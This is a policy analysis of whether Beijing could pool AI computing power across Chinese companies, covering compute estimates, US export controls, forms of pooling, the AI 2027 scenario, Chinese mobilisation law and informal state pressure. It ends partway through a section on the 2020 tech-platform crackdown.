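# Whether the Chinese State Could Pool Computing Power Across AI Companies, and How Anyone Would Know

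## Who owns AI chips in China and who governs them

Compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In China, private technology companies, state telecom operators and data centres backed by local governments each own part of it, while many of the best-known AI start-ups seem to rent most of what they use. US export controls keep advanced chips scarce in the country, which raises the question of whether the Chinese government could pool several owners' compute for one leading developer, and whether outsiders would notice. The answer depends on how many chips there are, who holds them and which officials can influence their use. Public estimates of the number of chips differ by a factor of two or more.

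### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor built or mainly used for AI work. Nvidia, an American company, makes the best-known ones, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. According to *AI Chip Users*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, developers use large fleets of these chips to do research and to train and run models.

In training, chips adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months until it predicts its training data well. Inference is running the finished model, for users or for research. A large training run needs a cluster, meaning many chips linked closely enough to work on one job, because the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. An operator can spread inference over many sites, because each copy of a model fits on one server or a few. Developers need both kinds of work at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing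 the AI Chip Users Explorer* finds that research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and inference the other half.

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

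Most Chinese fleets are smaller when counted in H100e. Based on estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips equal about 499,000 H100e, while nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, equal only 224,000. The unit understates the H20, which has so much memory bandwidth that it may outperform the H100 at inference. It may also overstate Huawei's chips, because it relies on the maker's rated performance and ignores software.

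### Owners, renters and agencies

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are the leading private owners of AI chips in China. They use the chips for their own models and products and rent out capacity through their cloud businesses. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own AI chips. The central government controls the country's three telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which also own AI chips and run data centres and clouds alongside their networks.

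It is harder to say which data centres count as local-government ones. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025), written for the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that more than 30 cities are developing such centres, with major technology firms and state-owned enterprises leading the work. A "municipal" centre may therefore have been built by a private company or a state telecom operator. Beijing has encouraged cities to build ahead of demand, which helps explain why some of the capacity is idle. Many of the sites in western China still do general computing and storage.

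How much computing power each group holds is unclear. Epoch AI puts all chips sold to companies based in mainland China into one "China" category, and warns that the label does not mean government ownership. It also counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that owns it, regardless of who uses it.

That convention matters for the specialist developers. Only DeepSeek has a known stock of its own. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the American controls began in 2022. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, appear to rent most of their compute, though there is little public information about their holdings. Zhipu has said that its GLM-5.3-Flash model ran on 100,000 Chinese-made chips during a trial before release. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an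 article in the state-run Global Times, relays the claim but does not name the cluster's owner. Such a trial would show inference at scale, which is easier than training.

Some of the chips these developers use may not appear in any Chinese owner's records. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The US government has never approved Blackwell chips for sale to China. If DePue is right, the developers either rented the chips abroad or got them through smugglers.

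Three central agencies have most of the say:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, decides which major investment projects and regional data-centre hubs go ahead, and oversees the National Data Administration.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses the telecom operators and sets targets and standards for the chip and data-centre industries.
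- The Cyberspace Administration of China decides which generative AI services may open to the public and enforces data-security rules, which gives it a voice on foreign chips too.

The Chinese government already has a programme meant to pool computing power across public and private data centres. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, lists this national computing network alongside vouchers that subsidise compute for users.

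### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest current estimate, that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That was a smaller share than before, and less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. Five US companies held 71 percent. The estimate of China's share is also the narrowest in coverage. It leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and because the dataset covers only five manufacturers, it leaves out every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei.

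ChinaTalk tried to count everything that Chinese users can reach, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total has four parts:

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
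| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

This is roughly 14 percent of the world total of about 20 million H100e. The two estimates are more consistent than they seem. The legally purchased chips and Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's estimate add up to about 1.16 million H100e, or just under 6 percent of the world total, which is close to Epoch AI's share. Nearly all of the rest of ChinaTalk's estimate is smuggled or rented chips.

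The smuggling estimates are the weakest numbers. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single smuggling case. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000 for smuggling through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the workloads of Chinese AI services, also reached a total of about 2.8 million, though its writer conceded that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

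The location of the chips matters as much for pooling as the total. ChinaTalk's count puts about 1.8 million H100e inside China, excluding the rented capacity. Beijing has legal authority over those chips but not over a foreign operator's server hall in Malaysia, although it could pressure the Chinese company that rents it.

Estimates of China's share near 11 and 15 percent also circulate, and both trace back to Epoch AI. The 11 percent figure appears in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, which took Epoch AI's ownership data and measured it in gigawatts of power. China's share is 11.5 percent in gigawatts but about 5 percent in H100e. Chinese hardware does less computing per watt, so measuring by power gives China a larger share. The H20 widens the gap because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed far more than its power draw.

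The 15 percent figure, which Tao attributes to Epoch AI along with a US share of about 70 percent, is older and counts something else. It appears to come from Epoch's survey of large AI clusters in the first half of 2025, which sorted known clusters by the country where they are located. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that almost three-quarters of advanced clusters were on US soil in May 2025, which is consistent with that US share. A survey of known clusters depends on which ones researchers can find, and a count by location assigns a Chinese company's cluster in Johor to Malaysia. The drop from 15 to 5 percent therefore mostly reflects a change of method, not a collapse within a year. ChinaTalk's count is also near 15 percent, but this is a coincidence.

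| China's share | Source | Unit | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Epoch AI | H100e | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 |
| About 11% | Europe 2031 | Gigawatts | The same chips | Early 2026 |
| About 14% | ChinaTalk | H100e | All chips within reach, including smuggled and rented | Mostly data to the end of 2025 |
| About 15% | Tao, crediting Epoch AI | Cluster performance | Known large clusters, by location | Probably early to mid-2025 |

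Chinese officials publish totals in another unit, the EFLOPS, which is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Tao reports 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers (FP16), whereas the H100e is based on 8-bit operations. Nvidia rates an H100 at roughly 0.00099 EFLOPS at 16 bits and 0.00198 at 8 bits. Dividing 788 EFLOPS by the 16-bit rating gives the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s. Dividing by the 8-bit rating would mistakenly halve that to 400,000.

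Even if the division is done correctly, any errors in the total carry over to the result. Chipmakers often advertise a second, doubled rating that holds only when half of a model's numbers are zero, and a national sum may mix the two ratings. It may also include old or unused processors. The official total has also risen suspiciously fast. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article points to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that put the total at 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. That is double the June figure and about 50% more than the 1,037 EFLOPS that the market researcher IDC had projected for the same date. Either construction far outpaced the forecast or the definition changed, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone. At 16 bits, 1,590 EFLOPS equals about 1.6 million H100s. This is fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China,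 but the match is only weak confirmation because so many of the definitions are loose.

### What US export controls restrict in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, first barred the sale of leading AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips for Chinese customers, and BIS tightened the limits in 2023 and again in 2025. According to RAND, separate controls on chipmaking equipment have delayed China's mass production of its own AI chips by years.

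Direct sales are now partly open. In January 2026, BIS began judging licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). It had previously presumed denial, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The policy covers chips with limited memory bandwidth and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations; an H100 or H200 scores about 15,800. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers receive (Federal Register, 2026). The US government also takes a 25 percent fee.

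Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed on 20 November that the H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip the US allows to be sold to China, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then halted H200 shipments without giving a reason. Beijing had by then restricted imports itself.

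Chinese companies could long avoid these controls by renting chips abroad, because the controls applied to shipments of hardware and not to remote use. BIS moved to close the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, far less than the million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese users rent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that separate sites working as one pool count together, so splitting the capacity between them does not avoid the limit. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,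 Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for US-headquartered customers.

The rule may prove less strict in practice than on paper. BIS will again decide on licences case by case, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists unsettled questions, including what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer. Compute used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt, which could spare part of the overseas capacity of a company such as ByteDance. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, as Singh reports from Nikkei Asia. Under strict enforcement, remote access would supply less than that, and Chinese developers would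 have to rely on chips inside the country.

Those chips are scarce relative to the number of companies that want them. RAND describes Chinese firms rationing their computing power and doing fewer and smaller training runs as a result. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the domestic chip supply in 2025 was too fragmented across developers to train models at the largest scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e in 2025, nearly as much as ChinaTalk finds in all of mainland China. No Chinese developer can come near that with its own share. Getting more chips from abroad depends on Washington's consent, but Beijing can change how the existing stock is divided by itself.

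## Five things that pooling compute could mean

People use "pooling" to describe most of the ways Beijing could change who uses China's AI chips. These range from an official letting one company import more chips than another to a state project that absorbs every major AI company, and either could leave one developer with far more compute than it has now. The table lists five arrangements that cover most of this range, ordered by how much control the government has over chips that are already running. The "leading lab" is whichever AI developer the state chooses to favour.

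| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who decides | Who loses capacity | Does the loser consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered chip supply | The companies that may buy them | Officials choose the buyers; the buyers choose the use | Companies that officials turn down | No |
| Spare-capacity trading | The same owners as before | Each owner and each customer | Nobody, if the chips were idle | Yes, owners sell willingly |
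| State-provided capacity | State-owned companies or local governments | The state, as owner | Other customers, if the site is full | Usually nobody asks them |
| Directed sharing | Private companies | Officials | The owners and their customers | The owners perhaps on paper, under pressure |
| Single national project | The state or the member companies | One management that works for the state | Every member except the one in charge | It hardly matters |

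In steered chip supply, the government decides which companies may obtain new chips, and how many. Officials can do this at the border, by approving or refusing imports, or at the factory, by telling a domestic chipmaker whom to serve first. They don't control the chips after delivery, so the buyer can train models on them, rent them out or leave them unused. This is the lightest form of control, but it can have large effects because the stock of AI chips grows so fast. If a country's stock doubles in a year, half of its chips at the end of that year are new. Officials who chose all the buyers have then decided who holds half the country's compute without reassigning any existing chips.

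Spare-capacity trading leaves chips with their owners, who offer idle capacity through a platform that the state runs or sponsors. The owner earns money from hardware that would otherwise sit unused, and the customer gets compute it might not have found elsewhere. But the owner decides what counts as spare, so a company that expects to need its chips next month can report them as busy.

State-provided capacity is compute that state-owned data centres give a developer free, cheaply or ahead of other customers. No private owner has to agree, because the state owns the data centres. The public budget bears the cost if a municipal data centre is half empty, while other tenants wait longer or leave if it is full. State ownership alone does not put a deal in this category. China Telecom, for example, is acting as an ordinary cloud company when it rents out servers at its usual price to anyone who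 pays.

Directed sharing means that private owners, at the government's request or order, give up capacity they would have used themselves. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (2026) describes three hypothetical ways Beijing might handle a Chinese model with the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic. In one, Zhipu gets a lucrative government contract, and the state helps to "persuade" (ChinaTalk's quotation marks) other Chinese model makers to sign away compute, both on the mainland and in South-East Asian data centres. The companies consent on paper, but few people would call it voluntary.

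Four ChinaTalk staff members gave that scenario probabilities ranging from 10 to 45 percent. They were mainly judging whether Beijing would keep such a model for itself, so the figures don't measure how likely compute sharing is. One of the four calls the scenario "nationalization". This shows how loosely people use these words, since the other labs in the scenario remain separate companies and keep working on their own models, only more slowly.

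A single national project goes further and puts the chips, staff and models of several companies under one management that works for the state. A company that shares under direction keeps its own researchers and plans and could ask for its chips back, whereas a company inside a national project has no separate research programme to return to. Its shareholders might still own the hardware on paper, so ownership is a poor guide to control in this case.

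### A test for state direction

State-directed allocation means that a user gets or is denied compute because of a government decision, when ordinary contracts would have led to a different result. If the user would have had the same compute on the same terms without that decision, the state did not direct the allocation, even if officials like the result.

To count as state direction, a government decision has to be about who gets compute. Every Chinese data centre depends on the government for land, electricity and licences, so if the comparison removed all state policy, every chip in China would count as state-directed. It makes more sense to hold general policy fixed and remove only the decision that favours or excludes particular users. Setting up a trading platform does not favour or exclude particular users, so spare-capacity trading usually does not count as state direction, though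 it would if the operator let a chosen lab buy first.

Four hypothetical cases show how the test works. In the first, a lab rents 20,000 chips from Alibaba at the market price. It would have got the same chips on the same terms without any official's involvement, so this is ordinary business. The deal may concentrate a lot of compute in one lab, but that also happens whenever one lab has more money than its rivals.

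Suppose a city pays half of a start-up's rental bill. The start-up would have had worse terms without the city, so the allocation counts as state-directed. How much compute the city moved depends on what the start-up would have rented without the subsidy. If it would have rented the same chips at full price, the subsidy saved the start-up money but moved no compute. If it could have afforded only half as many, the city is responsible for the other half. It therefore helps to ask about the quantity and the terms separately.

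Import approvals can reduce one company's compute without adding to another's. Suppose officials let one firm import 10,000 chips and refuse an identical order from another. The second firm has less compute than it would have had without the refusal. The first firm might have bought the same 10,000 chips if nobody had needed approval. The refusal weakens its competitor, but the first firm gets extra compute only if the refusal leaves more chips for it to buy.

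The most suspicious case is a cloud company that drops a paying customer after a ministry calls. The state directed the allocation if the customer would otherwise have kept its servers. The timing alone does not prove this, because the customer may have been behind on its bills, or the cloud company may already have wanted the servers back for its own models. Even proof that the ministry ordered the company to drop the customer would show only that the state denied someone compute. If the servers then go to the leading lab, and the cloud company would otherwise have kept them in its own business, this is directed sharing. If the cloud company puts them back on the open market, no compute has been pooled.

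### The AI 2027 scenario

The fullest published account of a single national project in China is AI 2027, a forecast written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The story follows AI development from mid-2025 through 2027, with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in the lead.

In the story, export controls have left Chinese developers short of compute by mid-2026. The best of them is DeepCent, a fictional stand-in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others, and it is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary of the Communist Party has long been suspicious of software companies, but hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalise AI research.

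The process takes about a year. At first, the companies only share ideas and mostly finish work already under way. By the end of 2026, they also share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide tasks among their data centres. One campus might train a new model while another runs experiments. Eventually all the best researchers join a collective that DeepCent leads. Meanwhile, the state builds a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with an enormous data centre for DeepCent and secure housing for researchers.

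In AI 2027, the collective uses almost half of China's AI compute by mid-2026, and over 80 percent of new chips go to the CDZ, although the summary page gives the share as all new chips. According to the main text, DeepCent is using "almost all" of the country's compute by August 2027, but the figures in a footnote add up to 75 percent.

By those figures, four-fifths of DeepCent's compute is in the CDZ, on new chips that the government sent there. The scenario ends in the strongest of the five arrangements, but most of the compute comes from steering chip supply on a huge scale, and much less comes from taking other companies' existing clusters. This makes the scenario somewhat easier to believe, because the state would have to disrupt fewer businesses.

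### What the authors argue and what they assume

Parts of this account are supported by arguments. Its estimate of China's compute adds together smuggled, domestic and legally imported chips. It also gives three reasons why the pool stays incomplete: recommendation algorithms and other services use some of the compute, many clusters are small and scattered, and some companies have already placed large orders and do not want to give everything to the national effort.

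AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Why America Wins*, argues that pooling is valuable because AI progress depends on how much compute a single project has, and both countries' chips are currently spread over many companies and uses. A country with fewer chips could therefore catch up by concentrating them better than its rival.

It does not follow that China's leaders would do this, and the scenario mostly assumes that they would. It gives the General Secretary a motive but gives readers little reason to think he would act on it. It does not explain which law or agency would move the chips, or what the companies would get in return. In the scenario, reluctant companies slow the process only slightly, and over 90 percent of new chips still go to the CDZ by the end of 2026.

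AI 2027 is more careful about the same problem in the United States. In its story, the White House considers using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to take data centres from weaker companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would be directed sharing by compulsion. A footnote says this would be a "political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, and suggests that the government might buy them off. There is no similar footnote about Chinese chief executives. Perhaps AI 2027 assumes that they could not resist, which is a common view but needs an argument.

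The numbers behind the AI 2027 scenario come from a supplement, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which is unrelated to Europe 2031's document of the same name. Dean supports his projections for American companies with their spending plans and revenues. For China, he projects that the share of compute going to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will rise from 40 to 90 percent by 2027, but he gives no reason for the increase. A few paragraphs earlier, he puts the starting share at 20 percent instead of 40.

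He also assumes that China's AGI developers can be counted as a single user. His table gives OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers a line each, but it has only one line for "China AGI development" from the start, including for 2024, when several competing companies were doing the work. The projection would be the same whether one national project or ten rival labs used all the compute. It is at most a forecast that China will use more of its compute for advanced AI.

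### What the authors have said since

*Why America Wins*, a post by the AI Futures Project, lists Chinese centralisation among its "conservative assumptions". It argues that the United States would stay ahead even if China pooled almost all of its compute by 2027 and American companies barely pooled theirs, and that relaxing any of these assumptions would make the American lead larger. Assuming conditions that favour China is a sensible way to make the conclusion more robust, but it means the post is not evidence that China will centralise.

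The status of the prediction is therefore unclear, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors have used rapid centralisation both as a best guess about China and as a deliberately generous assumption. Kokotajlo describes AI 2027 as a best guess in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He and his co-authors guessed what the near future would look like, then guessed the next year on that basis, and so on. He adds that a full story is much less likely to come true than a few specific claims, because some of its details are bound to be wrong.

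Their later work does not settle the matter. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, but it covers only 2025, before China changes course in the scenario. Scott Alexander, another co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, compared with five times in *Why America Wins*. That ratio concerns how much compute China has, not whether Beijing would pool it.

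The prediction had little outside support when it appeared. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) found no clear sign that Beijing had "woken up" to AGI, and cited a ChinaTalk debate that favoured the view that private companies were driving development while officials focused on practical uses. In July 2026, by which time the scenario has nearly half of China's compute working for one collective, ChinaTalk was still presenting a milder form of pooling as hypothetical. This counts against the scenario's timing, but not decisively. One ChinaTalk writer points out that a secret project would be fairly easy to hide, since outsiders do not know which chips are in Chinese data centres or how busy they are.

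### Why weak arrangements are poor evidence for strong ones

A government building a single national project would probably steer new chips towards it, as Beijing does in AI 2027. But governments also steer chips to protect domestic chipmakers, keep out foreign hardware they distrust, or help a local employer, so steering alone does not show that such a project has begun. Some of these aims spread compute more widely. For example, a city that subsidises its own start-up is competing with other cities for AI companies and has no interest in sending its chips to a national champion in Beijing.

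Evidence of a weak arrangement may barely change the probability of a stronger one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance that officials steer chip supply. If they do, there is a 30 percent chance that they go on to directed sharing, and if that happens, a 30 percent chance that the sharing grows into a single project. If the project requires all three steps, its probability is about 7 percent. Conclusive proof of steering would raise that only to 9 percent, because nearly all the doubt was about the later steps.

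The later steps are also harder to carry out, so a ministry that steers imports well may handle the others badly. Steering imports requires a list of applicants and the power to refuse them. Directing sharing requires officials to find out what each company's chips are doing, choose which work to interrupt and decide who pays for the lost business, while the companies have good reason to understate what they could spare. A national project would also require rival research teams to work together.

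Success with a weaker arrangement can make a stronger one less likely. If the leading lab can get enough compute from state-owned data centres, Beijing has less reason to confront Alibaba. A busy market in spare capacity would also reduce that reason. It would show that owners will sell capacity they are not using, but very little about whether ByteDance would give up the chips it uses to choose videos for users. Even AI 2027 mostly leaves that kind of work outside the pool.

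## How the state could make companies share

ByteDance is unlikely to give up the chips that run its video recommendations voluntarily, so officials would need a legal power to take them or some other leverage over the company. Chinese law gives the government broad powers over private property in a war or an emergency, but few that fit a peacetime race to build better AI, so officials would mostly depend on informal pressure. That pressure can be severe, and it has worked for stopping companies from doing things, but it would probably work less well for making them run a rival's training job for months.

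### What the law lets the government take

Requisition is the state's compulsory use of private property under a legal power, normally with compensation. The owner gets the property back afterwards, whereas in expropriation the state takes ownership permanently. The most relevant Chinese laws are the Civil Code (in force since 2021), the National Security Law (2015) and the National Defense Mobilization Law, which the legislature revised in August 2026. The revised law took effect on 1 October, and its text is in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), a page on a Communist Party website.

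| Power | Trigger | What it covers | Compensation | Does it reach rented server time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code: requisition | Disaster relief, epidemic control or other urgent needs | Buildings and movable goods | For use, damage and loss | The servers, yes; the service, doubtful |
| Mobilization Law: requisition or expropriation | Mobilisation, if state reserves fall short | Facilities, equipment, premises and supplies | "Fair and reasonable", for direct losses | The servers, yes; the service, doubtful |
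| Mobilization Law: priority supply | Mobilisation | Energy, equipment, technology, data, software and similar inputs to military work | For direct losses from taking on military work | Plausibly, if the user does military work |
| National Security Law: duty to assist | A national security need | No specific property | For property lost while assisting | Only as a request for help |

The Civil Code's phrase "other urgent needs" could cover many situations. But the Code requires officials to act under the authority and procedures set out in other laws, so a ministry could not take over a data centre under the Code alone.

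Server time is awkward to requisition because it is a service. The customer pays for chips and for the power, cooling, software and engineers that keep them working, so an official who seized the racks would still need the owner's staff. A lesser-known article of the Code, on mandatory state orders, fits server time better. It requires companies to sign contracts when the state places such an order, but here too another law would have to create the obligation. A cloud company could then have to rent capacity to a customer it did not choose.

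The National Security Law gives companies a vague duty to support the security services and the military, and to cooperate with security measures. An official could cite it when asking Alibaba for help, but the law does not specify how many chips Alibaba would have to provide.

### What mobilisation would change

The Mobilization Law is much more specific, but most of its powers apply only after the state has ordered a mobilisation. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, makes that decision when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are threatened. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they act.

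The law does not define "development interests". Hung Pu-chao, a political scientist at Tunghai University in Taiwan, argues that the term could cover technology and supply chains, and that China's own authorities would judge whether a threat exists (*中國新版《國防動員法》將生效 台灣應該擔心嗎？*, a Deutsche Welle article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, 2026). On that reading, falling behind the United States in AI might be enough to justify mobilisation. But the term is less new than the coverage suggests, as the National Defense Law has listed development interests as a ground for mobilisation since its 2020 revision. Beijing has not ordered a mobilisation on economic grounds since then.

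The state could also expropriate property before the new Mobilization Law. The National Defense Law already let it "expropriate or requisition" equipment and facilities for mobilisation, according to the official English text in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). The new Mobilization Law adds expropriation, with no duty to return the property, where the old one provided only for requisition.

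The April draft of the revision, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), gives the clearest details of requisition. It defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other supplies that organisations or individuals "own or use" for production, services or daily life. That definition covers servers, and it seems to apply to both the cloud company that owns them and the lab that rents them. The draft lists exemptions for household necessities and the supplies of places such as nurseries and care homes.

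The draft also makes pooling harder by allowing only the armed forces, the armed police or the militia to ask for property, which a local government then requisitions for them. A commercial lab can't apply. The army would have to say that it needed the servers and then let the lab use them, perhaps by making the lab a military contractor. Nothing in the draft clearly rules this out, but it is much narrower than a general power to help a national champion.

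Priority supply may be the easier route. Once mobilisation begins, companies that provide equipment, technology, data or software for military research and production must serve that work first. If the leading lab had a contract to develop a military AI system, its cloud provider might have to put the lab ahead of other customers, without the state seizing anything. The government would have to show, or at least claim, that the model counted as a military product. That claim would be plausible for a system that finds weaknesses in enemy networks, but less so for a chatbot.

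The government could also put telecommunications and information networks under official control after mobilisation, as 聯合新聞網's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍* (2026) reports. Officials might use that power to tell a data centre which jobs to run without changing who owns it. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells research on Chinese firms, notes that such special measures must now be necessary, reasonable and timely.

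Compensation could be the most contentious part. Direct losses might include the rent a cloud company failed to collect, but probably not the value of a model its researchers never finished or of customers it permanently lost. For a company such as ByteDance, those indirect losses could be much larger than the rent.

### Finding the chips

Some of the law's peacetime provisions may matter more for pooling than the wartime ones. The government must survey the country's "mobilisation potential" and keep the results up to date, and the organisations it surveys must supply accurate and complete information. Shen Ming-shih, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, says in HK01's *大修《國防動員法》提昇新質戰鬥力 理順軍地權責強化平戰轉換* that officials who know which factories can make a particular chip can requisition what they need faster in a war. A list of large AI clusters would help them requisition computing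 power in the same way.

The NDRC, which already approves data-centre hubs, has set up a department to handle the mobilisation committee's daily work, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸大修「國防動員法」 國家發改委增設「國防動員綜合司」* (2026). The NDRC could therefore hold both the plans for the data centres and the survey of what is inside them.

It is unclear whether the survey includes AI chips. Datenna claims that the law brings AI "explicitly" into the mobilisation system, but the article it cites mentions only advanced technologies and "emerging fields". HK01 reports that officials have not said whether AI is one of those fields.

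Existing rules for mobilising civilian vehicles show what a detailed system for sharing computing power could look like. The Shaanxi provincial government's *陕西省民用运力国防动员办法* (2007) puts a particular local office in charge of mobilising vehicles and entitles owners to compensation for direct losses. It also applies in peacetime, to approved military exercises and to disaster relief that troops take part in. Equivalent rules for data centres would have to settle who pays for the electricity, how much notice customers get and what happens to the data on the machines.

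### Pressure without a legal order

Officials seldom need to cite a law to influence a company. They can use guidance, an informal instruction that is often oral and unpublished. Companies usually follow it because the same officials, or their colleagues, make other decisions that affect them. The Cyberspace Administration decides whether a company's chatbot can open to the public, and MIIT, the industry ministry, licenses its data-centre business. The company may also want subsidies or permission to buy foreign chips. These powers have little to do with sharing compute, but a company that depends on them has reason to agree if officials ask it to share.

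The state is also a large customer, so it could offer a cloud company a government contract in return for capacity. The contract would give the company revenue to show its shareholders.

State shareholdings give officials a say in some companies. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) finds that the state typically holds minority stakes in private AI companies and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while the managers, often the founders, run the business. In 2021, for example, a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got to appoint one of its three directors. One director can learn a good deal about the company and object to decisions, but cannot alone commit its servers to a shared pool.

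The Communist Party has more formal power inside state-owned companies than private ones. In a state-owned company such as China Mobile, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, so the Party could direct the company's data centres through its ordinary management. Private companies must also allow Party organisations to operate. These give officials a channel into the company and a source of information, but they don't normally have a formal vote on how the company uses its chips.

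Investigation is the harshest of these tools. Large companies handle so much data and have so many dealings with competitors that a regulator can usually find something to investigate, and an inquiry can harm a company long before it ends. A threat to open one may leave no written record.

### Masks in 2020

The best recent example of the Chinese state taking charge of scarce goods from private companies is its control of medical supplies during the Covid-19 epidemic. At the end of January 2020, the central government took over the allocation of key medical supplies and forbade local governments to divert them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) posted representatives at important factories. In February, the government promised to buy surplus output so that manufacturers could expand production without worrying about unsold stock. Daily mask production passed 100 million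 by the end of that month.

Some local governments took what they needed anyway. In early February, the city of Dali in Yunnan province used a real emergency power to requisition 598 boxes of masks that were on their way to the Chongqing government. After a public outcry, Yunnan's provincial government ordered Dali to return them, and the authorities disciplined several city officials.

Central allocation worked on the whole, but masks are much easier to redistribute than compute. A mask made in Guangdong works in a Wuhan hospital without the manufacturer's help. Most of the masks were also newly made, so the state was steering new output with a guaranteed price, which is closer to steered chip supply than to directed sharing. And everyone could see the emergency, whereas it would be much harder to persuade companies, or local officials, that a lab in Hangzhou urgently needed their servers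 to catch up with OpenAI.

### The campaign against technology platforms

The regulatory campaign that began in late 2020 shows how much power Beijing has over the companies that own most of the private compute. On 3 November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In December, the market regulator began investigating Alibaba, and the following April it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for making merchants sell only on its platforms. Alibaba accepted the penalty and changed its practices.

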